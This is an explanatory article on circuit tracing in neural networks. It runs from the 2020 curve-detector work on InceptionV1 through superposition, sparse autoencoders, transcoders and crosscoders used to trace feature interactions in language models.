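# Circuit tracing: following how features interact across the layers of language and vision models

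## Layers, features and circuits

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a trained neural network arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's internal computation in terms people can understand. A researcher identifies the recognisable properties that the network represents at each layer as it processes one input, then measures how strongly each property contributes to later ones and to the output. Researchers first identified such circuits by hand around 2020, in an image classifier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, turned the practice into a general procedure for language models, and others have since applied it to models that classify or generate images.

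### Transformers, patches and convolutions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added.

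Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens: each of its parallel "heads" computes how much weight to give to every token it can read from, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The units in the middle, where the nonlinear function acts, are the layer's neurons, and the number each one produces is its activation. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer, one block of a transformer computes

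x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where x is the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into scores, or logits, one for each possible next token.

Much of circuit tracing depends on each layer adding its output to the residual stream. A layer "reads" the stream through a linear projection, and what it adds, or "writes", stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layer 3 can therefore pass information directly to layer 20. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a purely linear channel is unusual, since even residual networks, the most similar image models, apply nonlinear functions to theirs. The stream is also crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to it.

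Vision transformers keep this design and change the input. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer in place of words. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 512-by-512 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 1,024. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, which starts that patch's own residual stream. One extra position starts from a learned vector instead of a patch, gathers information from the patches through attention, and supplies the final state used to classify the image.

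In convolutional networks, the older design for images, each neuron takes its input from a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two kinds of neuron is then a small grid of numbers, 5 by 5 for instance, with one weight for each relative position. This makes every layer local and translation equivariant (shifting the image shifts the activations with it). In a vision transformer, only the MLP layers have these two properties. Attention can link any patch to any other, the links change from image to image, and the model has to learn from data which patches lie next to each other. A vision transformer therefore has no equivalent of the convolutional weight grid, where a researcher can see the shape of the connection between two features across space.

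### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a direction inside a model that is active for a recognisable property of the input or output. A direction is a linear combination of neurons, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across a layer, and it can consist of a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. The model has detectors for edges and curves in its early layers and for wheels and floppy ears in later ones.

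No definition of "feature" fully satisfies the field. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a protein-folding model might have discovered but chemists have not. They chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. In practice, a feature is usually whatever a particular tool extracts and a researcher can label, and a box marked "Texas" in a circuit diagram should be read in that sense.

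Some neurons correspond to a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a subtle shared property explained this, they generated images that excite the neuron, and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and no one can examine them separately.

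The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, in which two features are stored in a single number. The features f₁ and f₂ each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and only h = f₁ − f₂ is stored. The decoder takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂. It fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. That happens with probability p², so the method recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are. The method therefore needs features that are seldom active together and a nonlinear function to reduce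 the interference between them. Transformers have nonlinear functions in their MLP layers, and features in language are plausibly rare enough, since most concepts are absent from most sentences.

A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with each other. When one is active, those that overlap with it look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This was a toy network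 trained on synthetic data, and they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes separates them. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemanticity by training networks in which so few neurons fire at once that superposition cannot occur, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation is that a neuron that represents two features vaguely can predict the next token better than one that represents a single feature exactly and ignores the other.

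Since the neurons would not cooperate, researchers began to look for the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites one layer's activations as a few active features. It approximates the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and each fᵢ(x) says how active that feature is on this input. The encoder computes these activations with one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on a version with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.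 Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 sounds impossible, and in general it is; it can work only because nearly all of the 4,096 are zero at any one time.

SAE features are estimates of a model's real features, and one that looks convincing is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random initial values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

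### From a list of features to a circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin during training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this prompt as its introductory example of circuit tracing, which researchers use to find the intermediate steps that led a model from an input to an output.

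Suppose an SAE at every layer returned a list of active features that included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". The list would not show whether the model used the Texas feature to produce "Austin". The feature could be active only because Dallas and Texas usually appear together, and have no effect on the answer. An SAE cannot distinguish these cases because it is trained to reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them. (Transcoders, which have largely replaced SAEs in circuit tracing, imitate what an MLP layer computes from its input.) Finding out whether the Texas feature contributes to the answer requires knowing the connections between features. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026)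 adds the requirement that the subgraph implement a specific algorithmic function.

One feature has a direct effect on another when it writes something to the residual stream that the other reads. If the first has activation a and writes along direction d, and the second reads along direction e, the contribution is a(d·e). The dot product d·e is large when the two directions line up and zero when they are perpendicular. An attention head may carry the written vector to another token on the way, and Ameisen and colleagues still count this as direct because the effect passes through no other feature. An indirect effect passes through other features, as when a Dallas feature acts on a Texas feature, which acts on an Austin feature. Ameisen and colleagues draw only direct effects as edges in their attribution graphs, so an indirect effect appears as a path of several edges.

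The simplest case has three nodes. In a diagram from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), A acts on B both directly and through C. If raising A by one unit adds 2 to B directly and 3 to C, and each unit of C adds 4 to B, then the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is 3 × 4 = 12, and the total is 14. If C has a threshold that it fails to reach on another input, the indirect effect vanishes there and the total falls to 2, even though the network's weights haven't changed. Researchers therefore trace one input at a time. To measure the total effect, a researcher changes A and lets the change spread. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes only the value that passes from A to B and leaves what C receives as it was.

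*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which direct and total effects are uncorrelated, either because later layers erase what an earlier layer wrote or because they compensate for its loss, which the paper calls self-repair. Units in the middle of a circuit tend to have large indirect effects and units at its end large direct ones, so ranking units by their direct effect on the output favours those at the end.

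Claims about circuits are causal, but observation alone shows only correlation. If a Texas feature is active whenever the model answers "Austin", that doesn't show that the feature causes the answer. Shi and colleagues propose a six-level scale for claims about features. The lowest level requires only that something in the activations predicts the property, while the fifth requires an intervention in which changing the feature shifts the behaviour through the claimed pathway. Such interventions are easier in neural networks than in economies or patients, because a researcher can rerun the same input as often as needed with one number changed.

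Ablation removes a feature or component from the computation by setting its activation to zero or a typical value while the rest of the network runs. If the output changes, the ablated part contributed to it on that input, though an unchanged output may only mean that other parts compensated.

Steering sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, such as a multiple of the original or the original with its sign reversed. It can also turn on a feature that was inactive on the input. If the output then changes as one would expect from the feature's label, that supports both the label and the claim that the model uses the feature.

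A third technique, activation patching, replaces a component's value with the one it takes on a different input. Researchers commonly read the resulting change as the component's indirect effect. Intervention is better evidence than correlation, but its results still need interpreting. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds that the change is the sum of the effect through paths that contain the component and an interaction term that earlier patching studies had not separated out. When the two have opposite signs, they can cancel, making a component that matters appear to have no effect.

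The two accounts predict different effects of suppressing features on the Dallas prompt. If the model reaches "Austin" through the Texas feature, suppressing that feature should make "Austin" less likely, and suppressing the Dallas feature should weaken the Texas feature. If the model relies on a stored association, suppressing the Texas feature should have little effect on the answer. Both routes could also operate at once, in which case a tracing method has to estimate how much each contributes to the answer.

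## 2020: circuits between neurons in an image classifier

In March 2020, a group at OpenAI began a series of articles in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, about the inner workings of a single model, InceptionV1. The model was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a dataset whose categories include about a hundred kinds of dog. The first article, *Zoom In*, aimed to read the model's algorithms directly from its weights. The group mostly used single neurons as features, because most of the neurons they had studied closely seemed understandable.

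*Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the series, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. An instruction to multiply one number by 0.3 and add it to another means little to someone who doesn't know what the numbers stand for. Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that this is why people often inspect the weights in a network's first layer but seldom those in later layers. First-layer weights apply to pixels, whose meaning is obvious. In later layers, a researcher has to understand the neurons at both ends of a connection before interpreting the weight between them.

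### What a weight at one position means

Take a neuron j at position p in the image. Before the ReLU, its value is

z_j(p) = b_j + Σᵢ Σ_δ W_ij(δ) · aᵢ(p + δ)

where b_j is a constant, aᵢ(p + δ) is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer at a position displaced from p by δ, and W_ij(δ) is the weight for that displacement. In a 5-by-5 convolution δ takes 25 values, one for each weight in the grid. A positive weight in the top left corner means that activity of neuron i above and to the left of p excites neuron j. A negative weight there means that the same activity inhibits it, and a weight near zero means that it makes little difference. The grid is therefore a map of where one feature should or should not appear relative to another.

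The weights are the same for every image. To find how much each connection contributed to z on a particular image, a researcher multiplies its weight by the activation it acts on. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, used these products to check a neuron they believed detected curves. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, but the contributions came from the curves in the pictures. Attribution graphs for language models are also based on this product.

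The published grids are slightly idealised. Many of the neurons, including the curve detectors, sit behind a bottleneck, where one convolution compresses the previous layer into fewer channels and a second, with a wider kernel, is applied to the result. The group multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

### How the network builds a curve detector

Ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. The line detectors and early curve detectors together feed the ten neurons.

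When an early curve detector and a late one have the same orientation, the grid of weights between them is strongly positive along an arc in the shape of the curve, and slightly negative or zero around it. A short piece of curve at any point on the arc therefore increases the late detector's activation if it runs in the right direction. Olah and colleagues describe this as a search for "tangent curves". If the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. If their orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better.

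These weights also suggest how the later detectors improve on the earlier ones. The curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes, and the detectors in mixed3b don't have them. A reversed curve strongly excites the early detectors that prefer its orientation, and their negative weights to the later detector would outweigh the weak echo.

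In the next layer, features such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes take their input from the ten curve detectors, again arranged spatially to match the shape.

### Equivariance and invariance

A function f is invariant to a transformation g if the transformation leaves its output alone, f(g·x) = f(x). It is equivariant if the output changes in a matching way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

A dog-head detector that gives the same response whichever way the dog faces is invariant to reflection. Together, the ten curve detectors are roughly equivariant to rotation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats the detectors' activations at one position as a list of ten numbers. Rotating the image around that position by a tenth of a turn moves each number one place along the list. In the equation, g therefore rotates the image on the left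 side and reorders the neurons on the right.

Convolution makes a network equivariant to shifts by design, though *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) notes that image borders and pooling (a step that summarises neighbouring positions) can break this. InceptionV1 learned the rotated copies in training, without being designed to be equivariant to rotation.

Cammarata and colleagues tested this by rotating images that excited the curve detectors and recording the responses of the whole family. Each detector's response peaks at its preferred orientation. As the shape turns away from that orientation, the response falls and the next detector's response rises, until the family has covered the full circle. The preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps between neighbouring detectors. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations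 each, partly fill these gaps.

The same symmetry appears in the weights. If T rotates both features by the same angle, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the grid of weights rotated by that angle too. Olah and colleagues show this for four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. There are sixteen grids between them, but what a grid contains depends only on the angle between the two detectors, and there are four such angles. Someone who understands four grids can get the other twelve by rotation. The group chose these particular detectors because their weights are clean, and other members of the family fit the pattern less neatly.

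Rotated features can also be built from features that have no orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against an out-of-focus background. By factorising the weights into a few shared components, the researchers found the same two groups of input neurons behind all the detectors they examined, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture. Both groups responded in much the same way when the researchers rotated synthetic patterns. In each detector, the fine-texture group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse. The orientation therefore comes from this spatial arrangement, and rotating it gives the next member of the family. The researchers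 found similar detectors in three other convolutional networks, at 29 to 33 per cent of the network's depth.

Later layers often discard the orientation. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors of every orientation, each placed where that piece of the circle would be. InceptionV1 handles dog heads similarly, with reflection in place of rotation. Over three layers, it has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right, and the two inhibit each other. Neurons that both pathways excite then respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this elaborate solution, because the network could have used something cruder, such as a neuron excited by any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

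Rotation is most common in the early layers and left-right mirroring in the middle ones. Other families vary in size or hue. One template can explain many connections, which saves researchers a great deal of work, but they first have to find the families by going through the neurons. Later researchers tried to automate this search with a method called group crosscoders. The copies also aren't exact, so a researcher who reads only the template will miss any slight differences or exceptions in an individual neuron's connections.

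### How good the evidence was

Much of the series presents evidence that the neurons do what their labels suggest. In feature visualisation, a researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one neuron more active. For the curve detectors, the result was always a picture of curves, even when the group added a term that rewarded variety. This evidence is causal because the pixels were changed to raise the neuron's activation. However, it covers only the strongest responses, and a neuron could respond more weakly to something else that never appears in these pictures.

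Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated a particular curve detector. The images that activated it strongly had clear curves. But the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. When images were weighted by how much their level of activation adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remainder was labelling error, since the contributions from the previous layer revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The 55 per cent figure is stronger evidence that detecting curves is the neuron's main role than that it has no other role.

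The researchers tested the neurons on synthetic drawings, which gave them more control than photographs. Simple curves raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or filling made little difference. Sharp angles activated the neurons too, but less strongly, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The neurons were also fragile, as barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift their activation by several standard deviations. The simple account of their weights doesn't explain this fragility.

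The most demanding test was to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of how lines become curves. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The hand-made neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the original ones do, over a range of radii and orientations, but they were less tolerant of varied colours and textures. The algorithm that the group had read off the original weights is therefore enough to detect curves. It is harder to say whether the original neurons do anything more, because their circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role the group didn't understand.

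Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the model to misclassify animals that face right, as the account of mirrored pathways predicts. The group also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly, since nobody had tuned it, but it still learned families of curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. The researchers had sorted InceptionV1's neurons by eye and could easily have imposed a pattern on them, so this result is evidence that the families are real.

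### Why the approach stalled

Olah estimated that by mid-2020 the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of the neurons in the early layers. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on the curve family, which has ten neurons, but spent months on it. They maintained, however, that a researcher can usually grasp a family's main function at a glance.

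Polysemantic neurons were a worse obstacle, because more hours of work would not separate connections that share a weight. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that led the field away from neurons. The first is that neurons activate on many unrelated inputs, for which the paper cites *Zoom In* among other works.

*Zoom In* also offered an explanation, based on a circuit for cars. A neuron in a later layer, mixed4c, detects cars by the method described above: it responds to windows in the upper part of its grid and wheels in the lower part. One would expect the next layer to have a car neuron as well. Instead, the car neuron's strong connections lead to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network had possessed a clean car feature and then spread it over neurons with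 another job, and they called this superposition. The order of events mattered to the argument. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, the mixture could have been a failure to learn the difference, but here the separation came first. They suggested that the network saves neurons this way at little cost, because cars and dogs seldom appear together. (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now says that the two of them misread this circuit.)

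Under the 2020 interpretation, a researcher tracing the car feature into the next layer can't follow a single neuron, because each of the dog neurons carries part of the car signal. Each weight leading out of those neurons is used for both animals and vehicles. *Zoom In* already allowed for this by defining a feature as any direction. If n₁ and n₂ are directions in adjacent layers and W is the matrix of weights between the layers, the connection between the two features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. This formula works as well for a car feature spread over twenty neurons as for one confined to a single neuron. But the researcher has to know the directions first, and in 2020 the group had no general way to find them.

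## 2021 to 2024: from neurons to transcoder features

In 2023, researchers found a general way to extract feature directions, using sparse autoencoders. By then, work on circuits had moved from image classifiers to language models. Olah had joined Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues published their mathematical framework for transformers in 2021. They analysed models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, because they had made little progress in understanding MLPs.

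### Expanding a transformer into paths

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can multiply out the model's equation and get a sum in which every term is one route from an input token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at position t are

logits(t) = U E x_t + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t, s) · U W_h E x_s

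where x_s identifies the token at position s, E turns it into a vector, and U turns the final vector into logits. A_h(t, s) is the weight that head h gives to token s when it updates token t, and the matrix W_h determines what the head copies. The first term is the path that bypasses the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms follows one head from one token.

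The equation divides a head into two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") produces A_h by scoring pairs of tokens, which determines where the head reads from. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes after reading from a given token. This separation causes small errors. The QK circuit can match both "in" and "at" with an earlier "keep", but what the OV circuit then writes depends on "keep" alone. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

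Elhage and colleagues also proposed a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens, so the contributions of the paths add up. Later tracing methods adopted this technique, which is usually called frozen attention.

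Freezing attention hides why a head reads from a particular token. Elhage and colleagues, for example, found induction heads in two-layer models. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, an induction head at the next "Harry" reads from "Potter" and makes that token more likely. It reads from "Potter" because a head in the first layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. The induction head uses that information in its QK circuit, so a trace with frozen attention would miss the first head's role.

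MLP layers were a bigger obstacle, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A researcher can multiply the matrices along a path through frozen attention, but not through an MLP, because its function is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues suggested studying MLPs neuron by neuron, as the earlier group had done with InceptionV1, but they could interpret few of the neurons.

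### Features on either side of an MLP

With SAEs, researchers could find interpretable features before and after an MLP, but the MLP itself remained opaque. An SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose an earlier feature has activation z, a later one has activation z′, and y is the output of the MLP between them. A common estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is its activation times the gradient:

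z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

The last factor depends on the state of the MLP's neurons, and therefore on the rest of the input, so the estimate holds only near the input used to compute it.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. This single result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames fail to activate it on some other prompts. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how important the connection is on any one prompt.

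In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) accepted this limitation and measured effects on chosen inputs. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. The graphs include this remainder as error nodes, so the nodes together still account for each whole activation.

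To study how the model matches verbs to subjects, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure m was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Activation patching between the two inputs would measure a feature's effect on m exactly, but it takes a separate run for every feature. They approximated the result instead:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_other − a_original)

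Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate was usually close to the exact effect but too low in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two activations. For an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d, they multiplied three quantities: the gradient of m with respect to d, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the change in u. Where u could also affect d through an intermediate node, they subtracted that indirect effect. The result estimates how much of the change in the output passes through the edge.

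Marks and colleagues then set every node outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison favours the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they examined most closely handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". They limited it to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable, and it preserved only 21 per cent of performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the intervening clause and help carry this information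 past the clause.

A second experiment tested whether the features were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by using gender alone. They found 67 features that contributed to its decisions and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62 to 88 per cent, and to 93 per cent after some retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that people could understand the features well enough to choose which to remove. It is weaker evidence about the edges, because the researchers didn't need them to make that choice.

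### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP with something easier to trace. A transcoder receives the same input x as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but through features of which only a few are active at once. Others had proposed the idea without exploring it in detail. The transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

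where z lists the feature activations. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder has the same architecture and loss as an SAE, except that its target is the MLP's output instead of the input x. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, each transcoder had 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream.

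Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines how strongly an input activates the feature, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which the feature writes to the residual stream when active. A transcoder is still nonlinear, but each ReLU acts on a single feature. The direct path from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer is linear.

The edge formula follows from this. Before the ReLU, a later feature j has the value eⱼ · x + bⱼ, and x is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. If transcoders stand in for the earlier MLPs, each MLP's part of that sum is itself a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by their activations, plus a constant. The contribution of feature i at the same token therefore has the form given earlier for any direct effect, an activation times a dot product:

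edge(i → j) = zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ changes from one input to the next, but the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the formula for active features, so they could ignore the ReLU. To follow an effect through an attention head, they passed dᵢ through the head's OV matrix and multiplied the result by the head's frozen attention weight. They treated the normalisation before each layer as multiplication by a constant.

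For example, if a source feature has an activation of 2.0 and a dot product of 0.6 with its target, the edge is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. Other inputs add 0.5 and −0.3, for a total of 1.4. The target has a bias of −1.0, in effect a threshold of 1.0, so it fires with an activation of 0.4. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling the source while the other inputs stay the same.

| Source activation | Edge | Total input | Target activation |
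|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Doubling the source doubles the edge but quadruples the target's activation, because the threshold subtracts the same amount each time. Halving the source reduces the target's activation to zero. The edge measures the source's contribution to the target's total input before the threshold is applied. It equals the resulting change in activation only while the target stays active. In a real model, the source could also change the target's other inputs indirectly.

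The dot products also let researchers look for connections without running a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues compared encoder vectors with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary. For one GPT-2 feature, the closest matches included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that the feature responds to eastern European surnames. Comparing features with each other in the same way gives a list of possible causes for any later feature, which the gradient method could not provide. But a large dot product doesn't show that the earlier feature is often active, or that it is enough to push the later one over its threshold. The dot products also describe the transcoders, so they apply to the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate its MLPs.

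### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Transcoder features were about as easy to understand as SAE features in a blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, who examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

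They also compared how much each method damaged the model's predictions for a given number of active features. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models tested, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit the transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

Their main case study was a behaviour that others had already traced in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37. The earlier work had identified the MLP in layer 10 as important, and the transcoder graph led to the same layer. Features there receive information about the starting year through an attention head in layer 9. They are active for years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years. The fixed connections, which are computed without any prompt, also led back to two-digit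 numbers, although these make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance on the task. Matching that performance took many more neurons. But performance fell sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance.

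In another test, the researchers chose nine features at random from a later layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activated them without reading the text. For one feature, the graph led back to a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and they correctly guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. Five of the nine guesses were right and two were mostly right. One wrong guess was that a feature responded to biology as a field of study, when it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. Because they had to guess before seeing the answer, this is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known examples, though nine features is a very small sample.

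The same study showed that replacing many layers at once can distort feature activations. In the original model, the citation feature had an activation of about 12.5 on a test phrase, but only 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. Another feature distinguished "He was caught" from "He caught the ball", with activations of 20.0 and 0.8. With transcoders in the earlier layers, these became 16.5 and 9.0. A graph built from the transcoders would miss much of what made this feature selective. Dunefsky and colleagues suggested adding error nodes, as Marks and colleagues had done, to account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) later used transcoders of this kind to trace circuits in a biological model.

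### Crosscoders

Using a separate transcoder for each layer can also make a circuit look longer than it is. If a feature persists through ten layers, the separate dictionaries may represent it as ten features, each feeding the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a hypothetical circuit in which two features combine to form a third. Separate SAEs represent this circuit with 13 features, most of them repeats, when three would be enough. The model may also compute one feature partly in one layer and partly in the next, and then no single-layer dictionary contains all of it.

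A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers together. If a_l is the activation vector at layer l, then

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l a_l + b_enc)

a_l ≈ W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

All layers share the feature activations f, but each layer has its own decoder. A feature can therefore have a different direction at each layer and still count as one feature, because it is active on the same inputs. Training minimises the layers' total reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's activation, weighted by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors.

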